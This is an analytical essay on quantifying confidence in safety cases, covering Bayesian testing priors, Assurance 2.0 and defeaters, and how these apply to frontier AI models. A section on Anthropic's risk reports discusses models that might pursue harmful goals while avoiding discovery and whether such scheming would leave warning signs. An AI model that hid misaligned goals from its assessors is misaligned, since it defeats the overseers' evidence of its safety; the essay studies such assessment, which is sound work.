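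Yet regulators do certify airliners, and the airliners have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by the confidence that engineers have, before testing, that the software contains no critical faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, had already set out this approach formally. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, reduce it to one formula. Let c be the probability that the software has no critical faults, and q its failure probability per flight if it has some. The chance of n flights without a failure is

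c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If c is 90%, the chance of no failures is at least 90% over any number of flights. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare this with directly demonstrating a low failure rate for a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no failures by that method, one would have to show that the system fails, on average, at most once in 100,000 demands.

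A regulator would still worry about the other 10%, because faulty software might crash as many as one flight in a hundred. Testing reduces this worry, since software that bad would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 flights without a failure. Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the worst prediction, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The table shows the results for two levels of prior belief that the software has no faults.

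| Prior | Chance of no failure in the next 300 uses, after 300 clean trials | Next 3,000 uses | Next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 50% belief in no faults (worst case) | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 95% belief in no faults (worst case) | 99% | 96% | 95% |

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. The 96% chance of 3,000 further uses without failure after 300 successful trials is consistent with this rule. But the prior alone already guaranteed a chance of at least 95%, so the trials added about one percentage point to that minimum.

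Certifiers can also ask for less at the start. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions of flights in service. Rushby and colleagues argue that a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since worked out a version for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction from the record so far.

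The argument needs a good reason for the value of c. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that the reason could be that the same organisation's earlier products proved free of faults, or that its checks are known to catch a high share of faults. They concede that nobody can be certain a past product had no faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment, not yet done when they wrote, that would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements should have prevented.

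Clustered failures can undermine this argument too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% sure that a reactor's protection system has no faults. If the assessor also puts a 10% chance on successive tests tending to give the same result, in the worst case their confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 can't exceed about 87.5%, however many tests the system passes.

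Finally, it must be possible for the software to be free of faults. A single relevant failure reduces c to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby presume that developers understand almost completely how their system works, and nobody can claim to understand a large language model that well. If testers have bypassed a model's safeguards even once, its developer can't claim that the safeguards have no faults. The argument is better suited to small pieces of conventional software around the model, such as the code that cuts off a user's access.

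### Checking Bayesian methods for coverage

Many statisticians want Bayesian methods to pass frequentist checks as well. Suppose a developer will release a model once the posterior probability that p is below 1% reaches 95%. With the uniform prior, this takes 298 trials without a failure, and a model with p of exactly 1% would be wrongly approved 5% of the time. With the Jeffreys prior, it takes only 191, and the same model would be wrongly approved 15% of the time, even though the developer reports 95% confidence in both cases.

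A Bayesian could reply that the 95% is an average. If one drew many values of p from the Jeffreys prior and simulated a test for each, 95% of the upper limits would be above the true values of p. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this average from coverage at each fixed value of p, which credible intervals do not generally guarantee. The shortfall is often small. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) finds that, for counts of rare events in physics, 90% credible intervals from a uniform prior have at least 86% coverage.

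"Calibrated Bayes" means using Bayesian methods to make an interval and frequentist methods to check it. *Mass estimates for visual binaries with incomplete orbits* (2013), a study of how to weigh pairs of stars, simulated two observing campaigns 1,000 times each and confirmed that its credible intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The check can also limit the strength of a prior. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses an AI model's predictions as the prior for the share of galaxies that are spirals, and suggests giving the predictions as much weight as possible while the 90% intervals still contain the true share 90% of the time.

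The FDA's draft lets a company set the threshold for a Bayesian trial by either frequentist or Bayesian criteria. The company can choose a threshold that an ineffective drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual frequentist standard. If its prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, it can instead agree with the agency to interpret the posterior probability directly. It should then run simulations to estimate how often a trial's conclusion that a drug is effective would be correct, under a range of assumptions that includes pessimistic ones. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies allowed to use Bayesian methods must still justify the design.

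If coverage must hold at every value of p, a developer with good evidence that p is almost never near 1% still has to run extra trials to guard against that case. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) favors the Bayesian interval when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, but notes that this interval usually depends on the statistical model being right. For a new AI system, where both the prior and the model are open to doubt, the extra trials seem worthwhile.

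### Flattering priors

A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. Suppose the developer chooses a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 9,999, which carries about as much weight as data from 10,000 trials. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the frequentist limit. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises only to 0.05%, even though the observed failure rate is 0.33%.

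Bayesians reply that the developer has to write the prior down, so others can challenge it. The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the prior before the trial, show that they didn't pick only the favourable earlier studies, and report how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. A reviewer who learned that a prior was worth 10,000 trials, against 300 real ones, would know that the result came mostly from the prior. The reviewer could also calculate that this prior gave only a 3% chance of any failure in 300 trials, so a single failure would be a reason to doubt it.

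The company should also repeat the analysis with other priors, such as a sceptical prior, which makes good results harder to believe. The FDA considers a sceptical prior natural when several similar drugs have already failed. A developer whose earlier models all turned out to have weak safeguards would have similar grounds for using one.

Priors that favour the system can be hard to recognise. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a system has no faults and, if it has some, treats every failure probability as equally plausible. This prior looks pessimistic because a faulty system would fail half the time on average. But a system that fails that often would almost never pass 300 trials, so 300 trials without a failure raise the probability of no faults from 50% to 99.7%. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such priors "deceptive". Under their worst-case method, the same 50% belief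 and 300 clean trials give only about a 50% chance of a million uses without a failure.

Varying the prior therefore shows which claims the test can support. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put the 95% limit on p below 1%, so the claim that p is below 1% doesn't depend much on which one is used. But the chance of a million clean uses after the same test ranges from 0.03% to 99.7%, depending on the prior. A developer who claims that a million clean uses are likely would have to defend the prior, because the 300 trials provide very little support for that claim.

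## The view that arguments matter more than numbers

Trying several priors shows how much a result depends on the prior, but not whether the 300 trials were the right ones to run. If the testers never tried the trick that attackers will use, a low limit on p offers little assurance, whichever prior they chose. Many safety engineers therefore pay most attention to the reasoning that connects the tests to the top-level claim. They think a safety case persuades people by answering specific doubts, and that a single probability for the top-level claim can hide a flawed step in the reasoning.

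Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recount, for example, that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals in its boosters would behave in the cold. Managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns. The engineers' doubt was specific enough to investigate, but a risk figure for the whole shuttle did not show it.

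### Removing reasons for doubt

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) traces this approach to Francis Bacon, who proposed that confidence in a claim grows as people identify and eliminate reasons for doubting it. This is called eliminative induction, and it differs from counting favourable cases. A small test with a new kind of attack can therefore count for more than another 300 prompts of a kind already tested.

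Goodenough and colleagues write a typical step in a safety case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the remaining letters are defeaters. Suppose a developer claims that a model would not help anyone attack critical infrastructure, because it scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of exercises. A "rebutting" defeater contradicts the claim, for example if someone has already used the model to break into a water company. An "undermining" defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because a token limit held the score down. An "undercutting" defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, because a model could score badly on these exercises and still be good at real attacks. The developer can answer the undermining defeater by rerunning the exercises without the limit, but this would not answer the undercutting one, because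 the exercises could still be a poor test of the ability to carry out real attacks.

The formula ends in dots because nobody can list every defeater. Goodenough and colleagues propose measuring confidence by how many defeaters the assessors have identified and how many of those they have eliminated, which they call Baconian probability. An assessor who had found ten and eliminated eight would report eight out of ten. That does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is true, since the two remaining defeaters might be trivial or fatal. If a reviewer then thinks of an eleventh, the score drops to eight out of eleven, even though the assessor now understands the claim better. The count is a useful record of work done, but it depends on how thoroughly people search for defeaters, and a developer who hardly looks can easily get a perfect score.

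Developers are badly placed to carry out that search alone because they want to conclude that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the job to challengers inside and outside the company, who try to refute the safety case. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

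Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. A Bayesian would say this depends on whether the original figure already allowed for the doubt. If it did, removing the doubt should raise confidence. If nobody had thought of the doubt, confidence should fall when someone raises it and recover when someone answers it.

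### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby built these ideas into a method of the same name. Assessors first check whether each claim must be true if the claims supporting it are true. They then search for defeaters and either answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They attach probabilities only to an argument that has passed both stages. The goal is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision.

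Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of the cyber safety case. The claim is that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the company will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three supporting claims:

- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

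The times for the three stages (one, five and one) give a total of seven only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state this condition as a "sideclaim" so that a reviewer can challenge it. The evidence for the last supporting claim is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure. Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure, which more successful rehearsals would not rule out.

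Until someone resolves a defeater, assessors mark the claim it targets and every claim above it as unsupported, so one serious doubt is enough to stop the whole case, however strong the rest is. Assessors may accept minor doubts but must keep count of them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

### Multiplying confidence and adding up doubts

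Once an argument has passed, assessors estimate the probability that each of its lowest claims is true and work upwards. If a claim needs all its parts to be true and the parts are independent, its probability is the product of theirs. Three parts at 90% each give 0.9³, or about 73%. If the assessors don't know how the parts are related, they can add up the doubts instead. Three doubts of 10% make 30%, so confidence in the claim is at least 70%.

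The sum of doubts is a safe lower bound however the parts are related, and it is exact only if no two parts can be wrong at once. (Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact for independent doubts, but independent doubts sometimes coincide, and the sum then counts the overlap twice.)

The seven-day argument has seven parts: three lowest claims, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. With illustrative figures, such as 60% that the monitoring evidence supports its claim, Barrett and colleagues get about 20% by multiplying. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the other method guarantees nothing at all. They then ask how confident an assessor would have to be in each part to reach 95% overall, if all seven were equal. The two methods give

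p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 99.27%

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%.

Both figures round to the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues report. If confidence in each of the seven parts is instead 95%, confidence in the whole is only 70% by multiplying and 65% by adding up the doubts. A whole safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 70 parts, each would need about 99.93% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

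Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for forecasts such as whether executives would really take a model offline and bear the cost. (They tried getting probabilities of this kind from a panel of experts simulated with language models.)

Part of the difficulty comes from the method, in which every extra doubtful claim lowers the total. A developer who writes out a hidden assumption therefore gets a worse figure than one who leaves it hidden, even though the assumption is equally doubtful in both cases. This makes two developers' figures hard to compare unless they have broken down their arguments in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules, but no longer do so for general use. They found that confidence in the top-level claim always came out very low and revealed little about the argument itself.

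### When claims overlap or depend on one another

Their replacement, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, starts with why a claim has several parts. Sometimes the parts are different ways of checking the same thing. Suppose a developer claims that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run. Tests make the assessors 95% confident of this, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. Each check supports the claim by itself, so the assessors should be wrong only if both checks have missed something. If the checks fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Multiplying the two confidence levels would instead give 85.5%, as if the second check had weakened the case.

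Independence is itself a sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessors are 90% confident in it and multiply 99.5% by 90%, which gives just under 90%. They take this to mean that a second check adds little when its independence is doubtful. But the result can't be right, because testing alone gives 95%. If the two checks miss the same problems, the tests still support the claim at 95%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

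The 99.5% figure also leaves out the prior. If the assessors were already 90% confident before either check, an analysis that leaves them at 90% adds no information, and Bayes's formula gives 95% for the two checks together. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to examine beforehand how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. This should exclude a useless check, but a weak one could still be included and given too much weight.

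Other kinds of argument need different rules for combining confidence. If each part deals with a separate hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each part, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. The seven-day argument is a sequence, since the company can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed, so the right method is to multiply the confidence in each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby get 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%, before allowing for delays between stages.

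The table applies the rules to the same three parts, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. The row for stages in sequence uses 89% and 95% for the later stages, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
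| Stages in sequence | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | average | 85% |
| Each is enough alone, but all may miss the same problems | highest of the three | at least 90% |
| Each is enough alone, and they fail independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The answer ranges from 55% to 99.7%, and most of that variation comes from a judgement about how the argument works. An assessor who misreads the argument will get the wrong figure even if the three starting probabilities are correct.

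### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods since the 1990s. To build a Bayesian network, the assessor draws a diagram of claims and states how the probability of each depends on the others. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, the assessor might put 60% on "safe", 10% on "unsafe" and 30% on "could be either". Belief in safety is then 60%, and the "plausibility" of safety, which adds the uncommitted 30%, is 90%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for carrying separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument.

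The best-known critique is a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), which reviewed twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' worked examples, then altered them and looked for implausible results. They found such results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last had one that wasn't suited to this test.

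A common failure is that strong evidence for most claims masks a lack of evidence for another. If a developer has 99% confidence in the claims about nineteen hazards and 5% in the claim about a twentieth, the average is 94%, though any sensible reviewer would object to the twentieth. The average can also depend on how finely the developer divides the argument. A claim at 95% and another at 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, all still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

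A Bayesian-network technique produced perhaps the strangest result. In its inventors' example, assessors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and the calculated confidence in safety was 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.01%, meaning that assessors were almost certain the list was incomplete, the confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that none of this undermines Assurance 2.0, because assessors would have rejected such arguments before calculating anything, since nobody would accept a claim as true with only 5% confidence in it. They call the splitting example contrived, because each smaller body of evidence would normally justify less confidence. For the incomplete list of hazards, their own rule would give 0.009%.

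The reply works for extreme cases, but it puts a lot of weight on the earlier judgement that an argument is sound. Someone has to decide whether 60% or 80% confidence is enough to call a claim true, and Barrett and colleagues note that the method leaves such thresholds to its users. Their own seven-day example would probably have failed. Confidence of 48% in the detection claim means that it is more likely false than true, so a strict assessor would have stopped there. (They carried on in order to illustrate the calculation.)

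Even a carefully built network can produce a reassuring figure that hides a weak step. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one, with invented numbers, in which a program that passes its tests has a 99.5% chance of being correct, even though an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time. The figure is high mostly because the inputs already implied a 98.5% chance that the program was correct before testing. By varying the inputs, they traced the problem to how testers judge whether an output is right. Requiring a specification that is easier to check outputs against reduced the 33% to 13%, but the overall figure rose only from 99.5% to 99.85%.

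Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint is that hardly anyone has checked whether these techniques work. Only two of the twelve came with an empirical assessment. In the first, 31 Master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's ratings differed from theirs by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, roughly as much as the students' own ratings varied when they rated the same argument twice. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but the researchers had also used the students' ratings to set up the technique. In the second, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 of them agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

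Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods and one a positive view. But those who prefer to examine arguments also need evidence that their approach works. Sujan, Habli and colleagues found little evidence on how well safety cases work, and the missile defence review is a single anecdote. The counterexamples show that a formula can go badly wrong, but not that unaided reviewers do better.

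### Missing arguments in frontier AI safety cases

If the argument matters more than the numbers, many AI safety cases have a serious problem whatever their numbers are. Feakins and colleagues criticize the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues for placing evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks. Safety engineers expect an argument in between that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the case into the seven-day argument. Writing it out made it easier to see a serious reason to doubt it, which is that attackers try to avoid detection and some exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices.

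Feakins and colleagues also question how AI developers borrow from other industries. Developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but this justification holds only if developers also adopt the methods those fields use alongside them. Engineers in those fields identify hazards from the start of a project, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. A developer who begins the safety argument after the model is finished can't show that any of this happened.

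Their example is a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They would expect its safety case to start with the dangerous material in the training data, then cover the training that teaches the model to refuse, and then the remaining risk. A case written only to justify a release could become what they call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

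Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, goes further. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This defends safety cases as engineers intend them, but it doesn't help much with those that companies write shortly before a launch. Feakins and colleagues also haven't shown that their approach works for frontier models, and their worked argument is a basic sketch of two hazards.

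They expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for systems as complex and unpredictable as large AI models, but they would welcome industry standards that set target levels of safety. They also recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

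### The probability that a decision implies

Judging that a safety measure's cost is out of proportion requires at least a rough idea of how much risk the measure would remove. People who favour numbers argue that releasing a model likewise implies a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, as in the earlier example, release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A company that accepts those stakes and releases the model has acted as if the chance were below that threshold, even if its safety case contains no numbers. If the company states its figure, a regulator can ask where it came from.

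Stating probabilities as numbers can expose disagreements that words hide. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. They also point out that standards for aircraft and car software require less rigour for parts whose failure would do less harm. Someone has to decide how much less, and a rough estimate of the confidence lost makes that decision easier to defend.

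Those who put the argument first can accept most of this. But a decision to release a model implies only an upper limit on the company's estimate of the chance of danger, and finding that limit requires knowing how the company weighs harm against benefit. A company that puts the chance at 0.1% and one that puts it at 8% would both release the model. The implied figure is also not evidence of how dangerous the model is, because a reckless company's decision implies a low probability just as a careful company's does.

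A probability calculated from the bottom of an argument upward isn't trustworthy just because a probability is needed. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, rules out using doubt calculated this way for overall decisions. Assessors use it to track the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments.

A company can still use the implied limit without claiming to have calculated the risk. In the example, it would ask the people who know the case best whether the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 11, given the remaining doubts and the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. If none of them will say so, the company has a good reason not to release the model, even if it has answered every defeater on its list.

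## Where a prior for a new AI system can come from

Anyone who says that a new model has less than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous needs a prior, which is a belief about the model before it is tested. A few hundred clean trials don't revise that belief very far, and a new model has no track record of its own. A Bayesian can base the prior on a formal rule meant to express ignorance, the record of similar systems, the record of the developer's earlier models, or a probability supplied directly by experts. A more cautious Bayesian states only the few beliefs they can defend and works out the worst conclusion those beliefs allow.

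### Priors meant to express ignorance

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are often called "uninformative". They are appealing because statisticians defined them long before anyone built the model, so the developer can't skew them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior.

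But the uniform prior is not neutral, because someone could equally spread belief evenly over the logarithm of the failure probability p instead of over p itself. Then p is as likely to lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. This prior needs a smallest allowed value of p above zero, or the probabilities won't add up to 1. If that cut-off is one in a million, the chance that p is below 1 in 1,000 is 50% before any testing, and 300 trials without a failure give an upper 95% limit on p of 0.23%. If the cut-off is one in a billion, the limit is 0.13%. The uniform prior gives 0.99% from the same trials. All three priors could be said to represent ignorance, but their limits differ by a factor of more than seven, and part of the difference comes from a cut-off that no feasible test could check.

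Differences between priors would matter less if the tests produced many failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that with few or no failures, as is usual in safety testing, the conclusions depend heavily on any assumptions in the prior that go beyond what people actually know. A uniform prior is still a useful benchmark because it shows what the trials support without relying on the developer's experience, but it poorly represents anyone's beliefs about a model from a company that has already released a dozen others.

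### Choosing a reference class

An assessor can base a more informed prior on experience with other systems. The assessor puts the new model in a class of similar ones, finds what fraction of that class proved unsafe, and treats the new model as a random pick from the class.

Suppose a developer has released 20 models, and attackers got round the safeguards of eight of them within a month. With a uniform prior over the share of models with weak safeguards, the chance that the next model has weak safeguards is (8 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 41%. But the four latest models share a new kind of safeguard, and nobody has got round it yet. If only those four form the reference class, the chance is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%. The smaller class resembles the new model more closely but contains less evidence, and the most similar class contains only the new model, which has no record.

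No statistical rule determines which reference class is right, and a developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to argue for the 17% figure. A reviewer can at least ask the developer to report the estimate under several classes and to say whether it chose its class before seeing the results.

A prior based on a large reference class can be falsely precise. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) discusses Mil-Hdbk-217, an American military handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. Its figures look more accurate than they are, partly because they are based on so much testing. Those tests were done on older systems, in different environments and with different patterns of use. Using such figures as a prior and updating them in the ordinary way gives a range that is too narrow, because the calculation treats the new system as another sample of the old ones.

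### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

The models most similar to a new one are usually the same company's previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies on the company's earlier models to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage. Much of the argument concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to avoid discovery.

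The argument's first claim, headed "prior expectations", is that any model trained under the company's current practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have such goals. This claim is a prior, stated in words, because it applies before anyone has examined Opus 4.6 itself. Two further claims supply the evidence about that model, namely that an assessment found no sign of such goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessors.

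Anthropic gives three reasons for the prior. First, people had used its earlier models very widely, including for high-stakes work, without seeing the warning signs that such goals would probably produce. Second, the company considered its training tasks too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score the training environments from 0 to 100 for such incentives. No score was above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of the environments. Third, when researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

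The strength of the clean record as evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to reveal its goals. Suppose that, before anyone uses the model, there is a 10% chance that training has produced misaligned goals. If a model with those goals would reveal them 90% of the time, a clean record reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would reveal them half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. A model that always avoided risking exposure would leave no signs. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but thinks current models are very unlikely to arrive at such a strategy without failures along the way. It also reports that Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it scheme.

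The argument then has to show that the conclusion about Opus 4.5 also holds for Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires deployment experience with a predecessor that was trained similarly, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite an active search for them. Anthropic's earlier *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) set conditions for applying evidence about Claude Opus 4 to a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

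Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes the same kind of argument for Claude Mythos Preview under the heading "background expectations". Capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the argument from continuity less weight than before, but still counted it as some evidence. It also put limited confidence in the attempts to train misaligned models, because those experiments had used much weaker models.

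Anthropic is right to give earlier models less weight after a bigger jump, but it doesn't state in either document how much weight they received. Outsiders can't easily work it out because the public versions from February and April both omit, to protect intellectual property, some of the argument that the models are similar enough. In the April document, Anthropic promises the missing text to some external reviewers, who are better placed to judge the similarity than anyone else outside the company.

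Judging the size of a jump also requires tests that can measure it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a report from August in which Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model than in its earlier risk reports. Its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability. A developer in that position knows the new model is stronger than its predecessor but not by how much, so it has little basis for deciding how far to rely on the predecessor's record.

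### Discounting the old record

Statisticians have a formal way to give old data partial weight, called the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

prior for p ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^w × initial prior.

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) describes the power as a compromise between trusting the old data completely (w = 1) and ignoring them (w = 0). If a predecessor got through 10,000 trials without a failure, its likelihood is (1 − p)^10,000, and raising this to the power w gives (1 − p)^(10,000w). The old record then counts as 10,000w clean trials of the new model. With a uniform initial prior and 300 clean trials of the new model itself, the upper 95% limit is the value of p that solves

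(1 − p)^(10,000w + 301) = 0.05.

| Weight on the predecessor's record | Trials borrowed | Upper 95% limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.13% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.37% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.74% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% |

The choice of weight changes the limit by a factor of more than 30. At full weight, the result is almost the same as with the optimistic prior that a developer invented in the earlier example, but here the prior is based on real trials. Whether the result deserves more trust depends entirely on the justification for the weight.

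One option is to treat w as another unknown and update it along with p, but in this example the data barely change the estimate of w. The chance of 300 clean trials is 97% if the right weight is 100% and 87% if it is 20%, so the result hardly favours one over the other. If all weights start out equally plausible, their average is 50% before the new trials and 53% afterwards. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) reports a similar result in simulated medical trials, where the data did not contain enough information to override the prior on the weights.

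Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for a broad family of models, the learned weight shrinks to zero as more data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all. Even if they agree perfectly, the weight does not converge to 100%.

*Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* and similar work leave open what the best weight would be. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the most accurate predictions on average. With a single unknown p and N old trials, it is

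w = 1/(2ND + 1),

where D measures how different the two systems are. (It is the average amount by which one trial of the old system favours the old failure probability over the new one, on a logarithmic scale.) If the systems are identical, D is zero and the old data deserve full weight. Suppose instead that the predecessor fails once in 10,000 uses and the new model once in 1,000. Then D is about 0.00067, the best weight for 10,000 old trials is about 7%, and they are worth about 700 trials of the new model. Even a billion old trials would be worth no more than about 750, because they would only measure the wrong failure probability more precisely.

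This explains why it can be right for the learned weight to shrink to zero. As the old record grows, an ever smaller weight keeps the number of borrowed trials near the cap. Reznik considers it a real loss that the weight doesn't reach 100% when the data agree.

D is hard to estimate in a safety case because it depends on the new model's failure probability, which the developer is trying to find out. Reznik shows that the weight needn't be exact, since doubling it reduces accuracy only slightly, but a badly wrong guess about D matters. If the new model fails once in 100 uses, the cap falls from about 750 trials to about 53. These figures are rough because the formula is mainly a large-sample result, and a predecessor that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably produce only one or two failures in the whole record. The formula is also designed for accurate predictions, whereas a safety assessor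 would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends starting from the old system's reliability and estimating directly how the modifications are likely to have changed it. Only expert judgement can provide that estimate, and the uncertainty about the change will often outweigh the information in the old data. For a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, this seems more accurate than giving the old data a low weight, which accounts for the weakness of the old evidence but not for the fact that the new model may well be worse.

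### A belief that the new system is no worse

Some engineers replace the weight with a belief that is easier to argue about, namely that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to new software that people think is better than the system it replaces. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to a new version of a self-driving car or to the same car in a new environment.

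*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through a city's winter. The assessor wants to know how safe it will be in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

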